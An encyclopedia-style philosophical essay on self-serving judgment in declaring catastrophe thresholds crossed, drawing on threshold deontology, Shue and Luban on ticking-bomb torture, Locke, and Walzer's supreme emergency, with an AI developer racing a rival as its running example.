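# Who may declare a catastrophe threshold crossed: self-serving judgment by interested parties

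## Constraints, catastrophe thresholds and the party that declares them crossed

Most people accept moral rules against killing, torturing or endangering others, but many also think it is permissible to break such a rule when enough lives depend on doing so. Whoever judges whether enough lives depend on it may have a stake in the answer. For example, a company's directors may believe that their product could kill a very large number of people, but also that if they stop, a rival building a similar product with less care will take over the market. They must decide whether to go ahead, and they stand to make a great deal of money if they do.

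Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has described its own position in nearly these terms. In its share prospectus of October 2026, quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Business Today (2026) reported that the company builds the technology anyway because it believes powerful AI is coming whether or not any one firm builds it, so safety-focused developers should be at the front. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic adds that the world could end up "less safe" if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, though it says this situation has not yet arisen.

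This is a replacement argument, the claim that refraining is pointless or harmful because someone else, perhaps someone worse, will act instead. It may well be correct even though the company has a stake in it, but that stake affects how far an outsider should take the company's word for it.

### Constraints and their limits

A constraint is a moral rule against doing something to people that holds even when breaking it would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the standard example, Transplant. Five people in a hospital will die unless each gets a new organ, and their surgeon is also treating a healthy man whose body could supply everything they need. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, seem committed to letting the surgeon kill the healthy patient, provided the killing has no further effects. Deontologists forbid the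 killing because they hold that some acts are wrong even when their results are better.

Suppose the healthy patient carries the only antibodies against a plague, that extracting them will kill him, and that a million people will die without them. Absolutists still forbid the killing, and they accept what follows from a saying Kant endorsed, "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists hold that the constraint binds until the harm from keeping it becomes catastrophic, and that one may then override it. The level of harm at which this happens is the override threshold. The ticking bomb case, in which torturing one prisoner would save a city, has the same structure.

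Some threshold deontologists set one fixed level for every constraint. Others use a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs a bigger catastrophe to justify it. Both have trouble explaining why the line falls where it does, for example why a thousand lives would justify torture but nine hundred would not. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has pointed out that someone one life short of the threshold could reach it by putting one more person in danger, and then kill an innocent person to save the whole group. The example is artificial, but people making real decisions can also add to the stakes they later cite. For example, a company that joins a race makes it more crowded, and may then cite the crowding as its reason for hurrying.

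Like deontologists, rule consequentialists need an exception of this kind. They judge acts by the set of rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone absorbed it, but they let people break a rule when catastrophe threatens, according to the handbook chapter *Deontology*.

Self-serving judgment remains a problem even if a company denies that it breaks any constraint. Some deontologists think constraints cover only the harm a person intends, so that good enough results can justify harm one merely foresees or risks. Some exempt acts that only enable another person to do harm, and this exemption would cover a developer whose customer builds a weapon. On these views, the decision depends on ordinary weighing of good and bad results, with no threshold to cross. The same directors would still be estimating how much harm is coming and from whom.

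### What someone has to judge

In Transplant, the philosopher telling the story supplies the facts: the organs will save the five, there are no other organs, and nobody will find out. Outside such stories, someone has to establish such facts and then declare whether the threshold has been crossed. The certifier is whoever has the authority to do so. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals.

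A certifier who wants to declare an override threshold crossed must judge how large the harm is, how likely it is, whether breaking the constraint would prevent it, and whether a milder course would be enough.

The size of a catastrophe can be judged by the ratio of people saved to people killed or by the difference between the two numbers. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated how confident they were that a man should carry out a plan that kills bystanders and saves others from a terrorist attack. When the plan killed 99 to save 100, most were confident that he should not. They split about evenly when it killed one to save two, and most were confident that he should when it killed one to save 100. Yet the ratings were nearly the same for killing one to save two, ten to save 20 and 100 to save 200. People seem to have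 considered the ratio and ignored the difference. The researchers know of no threshold theory that explicitly addresses which of the two should count.

If the company in the opening example is free to choose the measure, it can reach either answer on whether the catastrophe threshold has been crossed. Suppose the rival's product has an 11 percent chance of killing a billion people and the company's own has a 10 percent chance. Replacing the rival's product then saves ten million lives in expectation (110 million minus 100 million), which almost anyone would count as averting a catastrophe. But the ratio of expected deaths is 1.1 to 1, close to the trade that most participants refused. The comparison with the experiment is loose, because both products endanger the same people, whereas the bystanders in the experiment were not in danger under both options.

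Philosophers have worked out less about how likely a catastrophe must be than about how large. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, discusses a common proposal that a person may act as long as her credence (her degree of belief) that the act would violate a constraint stays below some number. He worries that the number looks arbitrary, which is also an old objection to the override threshold. Ordinary judgment may be simpler. When Nelkin and colleagues varied both the chance of killing people and the number at risk, while holding the expected deaths at one, people's confidence followed the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost. A certifier could use that ratio, but only if she had decent probability estimates. The top of Amodei's range is two and a half times the bottom, while the company in the example rests its whole case on a gap of one percentage point.

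The act must also help prevent the catastrophe. Killing the plague patient achieves nothing if the antibodies don't work, and the company's going ahead achieves nothing morally unless it keeps the rival's product off the market, delays it or makes it safer. If the rival carries on, the public faces both products. If the two dangers are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 20 percent, about double the risk either company would impose alone.

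The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) describes constraints that one may override "especially if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe", a condition that requires ruling out every alternative. The company might share its safeguards with the rival, press for a law that binds them both, or do safety research without selling the dangerous product. Perhaps none of these would work, but each would cost the company money. A director therefore has to distinguish "this would fail" from "this would be worse for us", which is hard for someone in that position.

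All four answers have to favour overriding, so doubts compound. A certifier who is 80 percent sure of each answer, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 41 percent sure of all four. If a slight bias leads her to put each at 90 percent, the total rises to 66 percent. The case for overriding then seems probably right instead of probably wrong, though a critic would find no large mistake in any single step.

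### Two thresholds that pull in opposite directions

In AI policy, "threshold" usually refers to a capability threshold rather than a catastrophe threshold. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a company or a law treats as dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

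Confusing override thresholds with capability thresholds makes it hard to see which way a biased certifier would err. Crossing an override threshold gives a company permission to proceed, so a company that wants to proceed has a motive to overstate the danger by declaring that the emergency is real, the rival is dangerous and there is little time. Crossing a capability threshold brings costs and delay, so the same company has a motive to understate the danger by declaring that its latest model is below the threshold. A company that treats its constraints as absolute would have no override threshold, but it would still have to decide whether its model had reached a dangerous level of ability.

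The two convenient answers are consistent, since AI in general, or a rival's AI, may be an emergency while the company's own model is fairly safe. A critic who looks only for alarmism, or only for complacency, will therefore miss half of the problem. The critic needs to look for a series of answers, alarmed or calm as the occasion requires, that all let the company carry on.

A company sometimes profits from pausing. Anthropic's shares rose in November 2026 on the news that it had paused the release of its next model, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One has to check case by case whether a certifier gains from declaring a threshold crossed or from denying it.

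### Interested parties

An interested party is a decider who gains from a particular answer. The gain may be financial, such as revenue, share value or a job. It may also be ideological, when the answer vindicates the decider's mission, identity or past choices.

Financial and personal stakes often come together. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic presented its share sale as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the firm largely to help the world avoid those dangers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. Part of his answer was that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology. If that answer is wrong, he stands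 to lose both money and his reason for having spent his career as he did.

Critics of the companies have ideological interests too, and having them is not shameful. A researcher who has warned of AI catastrophe for twenty years would be an interested party if a government asked her to certify whether a new model was dangerous.

Psychologists disagree about how separate material interests are from identity-based ones. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses a proposal that material rewards bias people's thinking only to the extent that they affect identity. On this view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee more because being a coffee drinker is part of his identity than because he enjoys coffee. The evidence is unsettled, since similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks that have little to do with identity. If the proposal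 is right, a certifier who sells her shares has removed less of her bias than she may think.

### Motivated reasoning, lying and honest error

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favors the conclusion the reasoner wants while seeming impartial to them. The standard account comes from the psychologist Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines a motive as any wish about how a piece of reasoning comes out. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

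People with a directional goal try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw that conclusion only if they succeed. Bias enters when they search for material. They recall the memories, facts and rules of inference that help their case, without noticing how much else they know. Kunda describes this as an "illusion of objectivity". The same person might have built an equally respectable case for the opposite view if they had wanted to reach it.

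In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led extraverts and introverts to believe that either extraversion or introversion was beneficial. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when told that extraversion was beneficial. But the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, so people's knowledge of themselves limited how far they shifted their self-descriptions. Kunda also cites work by David Dunning and colleagues, who found that people flatter themselves more on ambiguous traits, and less when researchers make them use a specific definition. Self-serving judgment is therefore probably less constrained when people estimate how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is and what would prevent it.

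Motivated reasoning differs from lying. An executive who tells the public that a rival is dangerous while privately thinking it harmless is lying, and an investigator who read her messages might catch her. A motivated reasoner believes her own claims, so her private messages would match her public statements, but her sincerity is very weak evidence that she is right.

Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from honest error, in which a person wants the right answer but misses it through bad information or a poor method. Kunda points out that wanting to be accurate does not remove every bias. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a further obstacle, called observational equivalence. What people want to be true is very often what they already believe, so their wishes and prior beliefs predict the same judgment. In one attempt to separate the two, researchers recorded participants' beliefs about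 a policy and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias.

Amodei's case has the same difficulty. He says he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so his belief that careful builders make a difference may predate his stake in it. We would expect him to still hold that belief if the evidence supports it, but also if his position has made it hard to give up. His statements alone can't settle which explanation is right. That requires the views of people who saw the same evidence but had different interests.

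## Shue's argument against building rules on the ticking bomb

People usually defend exceptions to a constraint with an imagined emergency, and for torture the emergency is nearly always a ticking bomb. In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue granted that torture would be permissible in such a case, but by 2006 he had concluded that nobody should base policy on it. He changed his mind largely because of what a government would have to build to be ready for the exception, a problem that can arise for other constraints too.

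### What the case stipulates

In a typical version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture*, terrorists have hidden a small nuclear device in London that is about to go off. The police hold the group's leader, whom they know from intercepted calls and emails. He refuses to talk, the police have run out of other leads, and there is no time to evacuate the city. They think there is a reasonable chance he will talk if they torture him.

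The ticking bomb case has become more idealized since the political theorist Michael Walzer wrote an early version in 1973. In it, a captured rebel "knows or probably knows" where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. As the philosopher Jeff McMahan recounts in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, later writers made the bomb nuclear and made it certain that the captive had planted it. The strongest form of the case assumes four things: the interrogators have the right captive, they know that there is a bomb and that he can tell them where it is, only torture will get a true answer out of him in time, and they will do this only once.

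Real cases rarely come with such guarantees. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, discusses how police in the Philippines tortured a bomb-maker for weeks in 1995, nearly killing him, and learned of an al Qaeda plot to blow up eleven airliners. The police had heard of possible threats against the Pope, but they knew nothing about the airliners when they started, so the plot could not have been their reason, and they would have done the same to him if he had known nothing.

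Luban then asks what an interrogator should do when the odds are realistic. If one prisoner in fifty may know where a terrorist leader is hiding, should she torture all fifty? If a one percent chance of saving a thousand lives equals ten lives saved in expectation, does that justify torturing nine people? Someone who accepted torture in the ticking bomb case purely because of the numbers has no obvious point at which to refuse it.

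In *Torture*, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff (2006) thinks uncertainty proves much less than this. Bodyguards who see a man aim a gun at a head of state can't be sure it isn't a water pistol, but they should still shoot. He also imagines a gun that stops an attacker only once in a million shots and otherwise causes him terrible pain. He says a victim with no other weapon may fire it, because there is no reason to give up even a tiny chance of survival for the attacker's benefit.

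Steinhoff's examples are persuasive about a captive who planted the bomb, but they don't apply to the 49 prisoners who know nothing about the leader's hiding place. He suggests that belonging to a terrorist group may make a person liable to torture, even if that person doesn't know where the bomb is. But then the people who want the information will also be the ones who establish who belongs to the group.

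### From the concession to its withdrawal

Shue's first article on torture, *Torture* (1978), answers the argument that torture must sometimes be permissible because killing is worse and is sometimes permissible in war. Shue replies that soldiers in combat can usually fight back, whereas a torture victim is defenceless. A captive might end the torture by telling what he knows, but a captive who knows nothing cannot end it, and the torturer can't tell the two apart. Steinhoff objects that the laws of war let an army shell trenches from beyond the range of the enemy's guns. He reports that Shue has since moved away somewhat from the comparison with the laws of war.

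Near the end of the article, Shue considered a fanatic who has hidden a nuclear bomb in Paris. He could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like that one. But he warned that artificial cases make bad ethics, and that torture has a "metastatic tendency", meaning that it spreads through a government like cancer through a body. He therefore wanted all torture to remain illegal, and anyone who tortured in a supposed emergency to defend the act in court.

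Shue (2006), in *Torture in Dreamland*, returned to the imagined case and described two ways in which it improves on reality. It idealizes, by adding convenient features that real cases lack, such as the right man, a quick and accurate answer, and a single isolated use. It also abstracts, by leaving out the ugly features that real cases have. The most important thing it leaves out is the institution that would have to exist for torture to work. Put in steps, his argument is roughly this:

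1. Torturing the captive can save the city only if it produces the truth before the bomb goes off.
2. Getting the truth that fast from a committed enemy takes skill, which interrogators acquire through training and practice.
3. Training and practice require staff, methods, official authority and prisoners to practise on, all of them in place before anyone has heard of a bomb.
4. An organisation with these things will still be there after the emergency, and it will not limit itself to emergencies.
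5. A government therefore can't choose the rare justified act by itself. It can only choose whether to have a torture organisation.
6. The organisation would do more harm than the rare success could prevent, so the government should not have one.

A government that tried to avoid this by keeping no organisation and improvising when a bomb threat arose would be relying on amateurs. They would probably fail, and the case for torturing the captive depends on their succeeding.

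Shue gave up the moderate position he had left open in 1978, which condemns torture in general but allows a rare exception. He now thought that people could imagine rare torture but could not set up an institution that kept it rare, so the only workable rule was never to torture. He accepted that a country following this rule would be unprepared if the perfect case ever arrived. His view of the law did not change, since he had always wanted torture to be illegal, and he did not try to show that torture would still be wrong if every stipulation of the ticking bomb case were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists him with those who argue that torture can never be morally justified, which fairly describes his conclusion, though he reached it largely through claims about institutions.

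The second step is the most open to challenge. The encyclopedia describes a case supplied by a former police officer from New South Wales. On a very hot day, a man stole a car with a three-year-old asleep in the back, then abandoned it. Police caught him with property from the car in his pockets, but he denied everything. They beat him until he told them where the car was, and they found the child dehydrated but alive. The officers had no training in torture, and no institution had prepared them for it.

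The case shows that a government doesn't always need a torture organisation to get the truth quickly. But a car thief has little reason to hold out, and the police could check his answer by driving to the place he named. The interrogator's skill matters much more against an opponent who is willing to die and only has to lie convincingly for a few hours. Shue's second step is therefore weakest for small emergencies and strongest for the catastrophes that people use to justify the exception.

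### An intuition about one act, used to justify a practice

Luban mainly criticizes how people use the example. In the ticking bomb case, they judge one desperate decision by an official who would ordinarily never torture anyone. They then use that judgment to support guidelines, training and legal memoranda, which it did not cover. Real interrogation, he writes, is "a world of practices, not of ad hoc emergency measures". The question should be whether to have a profession of torturers, with teachers, research grants, and doctors who keep prisoners alive until they talk, and far fewer people would say yes to that.

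He also points out that in a real organisation, officials above the interrogator decide whether a prisoner is a genuine ticking-bomb case, and that this decision rests on difficult value judgments. Luban draws on the sociologist Robert Jackall, who found that managers push operational details down to their subordinates and so spare themselves guilty knowledge. An official can then certify an emergency without seeing what follows from it, while the interrogator knows only that the old rules no longer apply. This can go badly even if neither of them is greedy or cruel.

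What counts as an emergency can also expand. Interrogators usually want anything that might help them break up a terrorist organisation, and seldom ask where a bomb is. A defender of torture can reply that the organisation is the ticking bomb, but then the need for any useful intelligence would justify torture for as long as the organisation exists. Luban says that by this reasoning, Japan could have justified torturing captured Americans in the Second World War for information that might have helped it shoot down the plane that bombed Hiroshima.

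Public debate shifts in a similar way. Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, observes that once people admit they would abandon the rule at some point, the argument turns to how serious the stakes must be, and claims of urgency sway the outcome. Those claims often come from the officials who want permission, because they have the intelligence reports.

McMahan defends the thought experiment against Shue and Luban, including Luban's later essay *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (2009). He argues that imagined cases remove distracting details, and that this one shows most people do not believe in an absolute moral ban on torture. He thinks its real defect is the huge number of potential victims, which misleads people about why torture would be permissible. If the captive had instead ordered his men, somewhere unknown, to torture just one innocent person, McMahan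 thinks it could be permissible to torture the captive to stop them, even if he suffered more than the victim would have. McMahan's reason is that the captive is responsible for the fact that someone must suffer, so in fairness it should be him.

On this account, the justification depends on the captive's liability, meaning that by his own wrongdoing he has lost his right not to be harmed in this way. Harming people who have done nothing to lose that right requires what McMahan calls a lesser-evil justification, which applies only if the harm prevented is substantially greater than the harm inflicted. So the certifier mainly has to judge the captive's guilt if he is the one who would be harmed, but if the act would harm innocent people, the justification depends entirely on her estimate of the stakes.

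McMahan nevertheless reaches the same policy conclusion as the critics he is answering. He had already argued, in *Torture, Morality, and Law* (2006), that torture is justified in certain rare cases but that morality still demands a categorical legal ban. He reasoned that people who torture nearly always do so wrongly, and that protecting their victims matters more than giving legal cover to the occasional justified torturer. He adds that soldiers or police might actually face such a case, and that philosophers who refuse to discuss it would leave them without guidance.

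In *A Defense of Torture* (2005), the philosopher Fritz Allhoff argues that several leading moral theories permit torture in idealized cases, and that if Kantianism can't accommodate people's intuitions about the ticking bomb, this counts against Kantianism. He then suggests that rejecting such theories removes one obstacle to justifying torture in the real world. Shue can grant Allhoff the idealized case and still resist this last step, because a consequentialist who would torture the captive in the story could weigh the harms of a standing torture organisation and refuse to create one.

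### Torture warrants

The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges issue torture warrants. He argued that officials torture people anyway, and that bringing this into the open would be better than letting low-level officers do it without accountability. Because a warrant adds a stage of review, he could not see how it would lead to more torture. He compared it with wiretapping. In the early 1960s the attorney general could approve a national security wiretap alone, and the Kennedy administration allegedly tapped Martin Luther King's phones. Dershowitz thought no judge today would approve a tap on such flimsy grounds.

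The proposal deserves serious attention here because it changes who certifies that the threshold has been crossed. An interrogator under pressure to produce results would have to persuade someone who gains nothing from agreeing.

Steinhoff defends single acts of torture more broadly than most philosophers, but he thinks torture warrants are a terrible idea. The wiretap example compares officials who need a warrant with officials who need nobody's permission, whereas the alternative to torture warrants is a complete ban. An officer whose request is refused could still torture the prisoner and say afterwards that the judge hadn't grasped how serious the situation was. Steinhoff also cites the historian John Langbein, who counted 81 known cases of torture in England, where courts could not order it. On the European continent, where torture was part of the legal system, courts used it extensively.

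The historical contrast is suggestive, but legal permission alone may not explain it. Luban, also drawing on Langbein's work, explains that the old rules of proof required either a confession or several eyewitnesses for a conviction. Courts bound by those rules therefore had a reason to torture that had nothing to do with emergencies.

Langbein's other warning bears more directly on interested judgment. Once a state makes torture legitimate, he writes, it could develop "a constituency with a vested interest in perpetuating it". This constituency need not exist beforehand, because the exception creates it by giving people jobs, budgets and reputations that depend on there being more emergencies. Even a judge with no such interest would hear mainly from people who had one.

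*Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, makes a related point about the Bush administration, whose most senior officials approved certain interrogation techniques for a few limited cases. The essay treats this as a stricter requirement than a magistrate's warrant and notes that the practice spread anyway. But those officials were not independent, because they were fighting the war that the interrogations served. The episode is therefore better evidence about approval by senior interested parties than about approval by judges.

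Steinhoff himself would leave the decision to the individual. His model is the film *Dirty Harry*, in which a detective stands on a kidnapper's wounded leg to find out where he has hidden a girl who is running out of air. Steinhoff says the detective was right and recalls that the girl is saved. In the film the police find her dead, so his recollection idealizes the case. It matters to Steinhoff that the detective acts without the state's support. The detective may face charges, which might make him think twice, whereas an officer who knows in advance that the state will support him has much less reason to hesitate.

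### Accepting the penalty

Shue had proposed something similar in 1978. He thought a person who tortures in a supposed emergency should be in roughly the same position as someone who commits civil disobedience. The torturer breaks the law openly and then has to convince a jury that the act was necessary. If the case really resembled the imagined one, a judge could be expected to suspend the sentence.

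The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The ticking bomb problem*, proposed a harsher version in which the torturer should turn herself in at once and plead guilty. He argues that if the situation was grave enough for torture, it was also grave enough to oblige her to lose her job and go to prison. A court might reduce her sentence if the danger was real and she confessed voluntarily, but she should still serve some time. A torturer who does not confess should get no leniency because of the emergency. Quiggin also thinks open confession damages the law less than escaping punishment does, because few people will follow the example unless they face an equally extreme situation.

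Both proposals test whether a claim of emergency is sincere by exposing the officer who makes it to serious personal consequences. These will usually deter an officer who would torture because it is quicker than ordinary detective work or because her superiors want results, but one who truly believes that thousands are about to die has a strong reason to act even if it ends her career. Shue's proposal tests her confidence in her own judgment, since she faces the consequences mainly if a court finds that she misjudged the situation, while Quiggin's tests how much she is willing to give up, since she faces them even if she was right.

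The police who beat the car thief would have failed Quiggin's test. In their statements, they left out the beating and said the thief had volunteered the location, and his lawyer then cited this supposed cooperation when asking for a lighter sentence. The officers may well have been sincere about the child. But nobody outside the room could examine their judgment, and the next officers to claim an emergency would have had no reason to expect a trial.

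In Germany in 2002, Wolfgang Daschner, a senior police officer in Frankfurt, ordered his officers to threaten a kidnapper with pain unless he revealed where he had put an eleven-year-old boy. The kidnapper told them, but the boy was already dead. Daschner had put his order in writing, so his decision could be examined in a way that the Australian officers' could not. A court convicted him but imposed only a warning and a suspended fine, so the next officer in his position would reasonably expect a light punishment.

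Readers of Quiggin's post raised this difficulty at once. One of them, Dan Hardie, pointed out that a jury might acquit the torturer, which would probably encourage more torture. Others asked how it could be right to punish someone for doing the right thing. McMahan leans toward denying torturers a necessity defence and thinks even a justified torturer should perhaps hope for no more than an excuse or a lenient sentence. According to *Heaven*, the judge Richard Posner would ban torture and make unacknowledged exceptions in rare cases, because any regular procedure would lead to overuse. That avoids building an institution, but it also removes the test, since nobody has to admit to the torture.

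Even a severe penalty can't screen out every self-serving claim, because it deters people who don't believe their own claims, and a motivated reasoner believes hers. Someone with an ideological interest may even welcome a trial for the audience it gives her. The prospect of prison might still improve a motivated reasoner's judgment by giving her a reason to look for mistakes beforehand. The penalty also has to fall on the person who declared the emergency. In the organisations Luban describes, that official could go unpunished while the interrogator went to prison.

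### When the argument applies to other constraints

Shue's argument extends beyond torture to any permission that people defend with an imagined emergency, if being ready for the emergency requires a standing organisation whose ordinary conduct would do more harm than the permission could prevent. Such a permission is a mistake even if the imagined emergency would be a true exception to the constraint.

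The argument therefore does not apply where people can act well without preparation, or where preparation is harmless. A hiker can break into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard without an institution that trains people to break in. A fire brigade does keep trained staff between fires, but their practice hurts nobody.

There must also be good reason to expect the exception to spread. In an example from Steinhoff, Britain's emergency measures against terrorists, including limits on the right to silence and longer detention before trial, later became part of ordinary criminal law. This is some evidence that even emergency powers much milder than torture spread, though a few examples can't show how often this happens.

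The argument also depends on real emergencies being rare, or at least hard to recognise. A ban on torture does little harm if ticking bombs almost never occur, or if officials could seldom tell when they had found one. Armed police also have training, budgets and an interest in their own importance, and they sometimes kill people they shouldn't. But they meet armed attackers fairly often and can usually see the weapon, so the case for having them doesn't depend on an imagined emergency.

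An AI company that builds a dangerous product because a rival would build a worse one easily meets some of these conditions. Its staff, money and expertise are in place before anyone establishes that there is an emergency, and they will remain after the emergency ends. It is much less clear that the company's ordinary business does more harm than good, since its products are also useful, and a critic would have to argue for that separately. The people the company endangers have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm, so it would need a lesser-evil justification.

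Rarity is the hardest condition to apply. If the company says that a reckless rival will always be close behind, it describes a permanent situation, much like the claim that al Qaeda is itself the ticking bomb. Shue's argument that rare exceptions don't stay rare would not refute this, because the company never said the exception was rare. A critic would have to examine the claim about the rival directly. The argument fits better with a strict safety policy that has a clause for unusual circumstances, since such a policy depends on those circumstances staying unusual.

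## Philosophical arguments about judging one's own emergency

Shue's case against emergency torture depends on the organisation a government would have to build. An older objection, that people judge badly when they have a stake in the answer, applies even when one person decides once and builds no organisation.

### Locke on judges in their own cases

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) imagines a state of nature, in which people share no government and anyone may punish a person who breaks the moral law. Locke grants that "self-love will make men partial to themselves and their friends" and that passion and revenge will lead them to punish others too harshly (quoted in LitCharts, *Nature, War, and Civil Society*). He says civil government is the proper remedy.

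In Locke's account, people who judge their own cases err both by excusing themselves and by condemning others. The company in the opening example could make both errors by overrating its own product's safety and its rival's recklessness.

Locke applies the principle to rulers too. An absolute monarch's subjects can appeal to nobody above him, so he remains the judge of his own quarrels with them. Locke concludes that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government. In his view, an officeholder is a proper judge only if the people affected can take their complaint to somebody else.

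Locke allowed a traveller to kill a highwayman who attacks him, because the law can't protect the traveller in time. His principle against judging one's own case therefore applies most strongly when there is time to ask someone else. People who claim an emergency usually say that there isn't, so the interested party also judges whether there is time.

### How much the threshold leaves open

An override threshold leaves more room for self-serving judgment than a flat prohibition does. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina tried to reduce that room by adding constraints to cost-benefit analysis as mathematical functions that specify how much good must be at stake before an official may override a constraint. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, replies that their approach is still "susceptible to political abuse because of the many degrees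 of freedom" it leaves, meaning the choices the formula's user must still make.

Some of these choices concern which act the constraint forbids. Wonnell asks whether a constraint forbids speakers to say things that harm people, and whether one forbids governments to interfere with people's choice of business partners. There may be right answers, but an official who already wants a policy can pick the answers that support it. Similarly, an AI company can say that its critics need a special justification for stopping it, while the critics can say that the company needs one for endangering them.

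Setting a threshold also requires choosing numbers. Wonnell suggests that people might accept killing ten innocents only to save ten thousand, a ratio of a thousand to one. Under the same ratio, it would be impermissible to kill ten million people to save a human race of seven billion, a conclusion that seems wrong to him. A formula that matched people's intuitions would have to change with the scale of the disaster, and someone would have to decide how.

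A certifier who faces five of these choices, each with two defensible options, can do the calculation in 32 ways. On Kunda's account, a motivated reasoner needs to find only one that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Alexander objects to threshold deontology itself, whoever applies it. As the legal philosopher Michael Moore puts it in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Alexander worries that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

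Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, discusses a related argument by the philosopher Anthony Ellis that nothing can settle where the threshold lies. Ellis holds that murder is wrong in itself, while saving lives matters because of its results, and he sees no common scale for weighing the two. If he is right, a certifier who sets the threshold where it suits her has made no mistake that anyone could point out.

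Cook replies that the threshold is a range. If killing one innocent person would save between, say, 50 and 100 lives, killing and refusing to kill are both permissible, and above 100 killing is required. This makes the change less abrupt but self-interest harder to criticise, because someone deciding within the range may choose whichever option benefits her. Cook's method for finding the range is more useful against abuse, because he would appeal democratically to ordinary people's moral intuitions instead of letting the interested party choose the level. She would still estimate how many lives are at stake.

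Moore answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the more stringent obligation takes priority on both sides of the threshold. Applying this single principle would make the theory less ad hoc, but it gives little protection against a decision-maker who benefits from finding one obligation more stringent than the other.

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, addresses another of Alexander's complaints, that threshold deontologists treat victims as "expendable resources" once the stakes are high enough. She imagines Janik, who can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people only by killing a bystander who has the detonator inside him. Janik should do it, but we would worry about his character if he did it with the excitement and pride a rich woman might feel in giving a million dollars to save 10,000 lives. On Johnson's view, the constraint still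 applies to him in that he should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, and may often owe reparations.

Remorse is a poor safeguard against self-serving judgment, since a motivated reasoner can feel it sincerely. Reparations would be a better safeguard, because they reduce what the person deciding gains by declaring the threshold crossed.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer allows an exception to one of the firmest constraints in war, the rule against deliberately attacking civilians. He holds that a state may attack them in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities. Bertram (2005) explains in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* that Walzer thinks the bombing was justified only until early 1942,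 while Britain faced national annihilation and had no other effective weapon against Nazi Germany. He does not defend the firebombing of Hamburg in 1943 or the bombing of Dresden in 1945. By his reckoning, Britain continued for about three years after its justification had lapsed, and the government that had declared the emergency was also responsible for recognizing when it had ended.

The philosopher C.A.J. Coady objects that Walzer is much more lenient toward states than toward other armed groups. Walzer makes allowances for the uncertainty political leaders face when they decide to attack civilians, but none for insurgents. Bertram gives the example of the cleric Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who defended Palestinian suicide bombings as necessary because Palestinians had no other means of confronting their enemies. The writer Oliver Kamm quoted Walzer against him, but Qaradawi's argument has the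 same form as Walzer's defence of the early British bombing. Bertram concludes that either everyone may invoke supreme emergency or no one may, and he and Coady both think no one may. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, argues that if one accepts the exemption, it does justify terrorism against innocent people.

An exception isn't mistaken just because every side will claim it. Murderers claim self-defence, and we keep the defence because courts examine their claims. Bertram says that a claim of supreme emergency would also need argument and evidence. But warring parties rarely have a court that can rule before the bombing starts, so each side judges its own claim.

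Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's doctrine as "tightly cabined", since it covers only attacks that are truly necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. According to a review in *Dissent*, Coady finds the idea too elastic because it lets people apply their own views of what counts as a supreme emergency. Both may be right, since Lund describes how a careful philosopher would apply the doctrine, while Coady worries about how other people would apply it.

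Even a writer as thoughtful as Walzer treated very different situations as reasons for breaking a moral rule. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Coady points out that Walzer's 1973 paper on politicians who must do wrong considered torture to save hundreds of people, and even a bribe to win votes. In his later work, the trigger was the devastation of a whole people or its way of life. This change is no sign of self-serving drift, since Walzer was making his exception stricter over the years.

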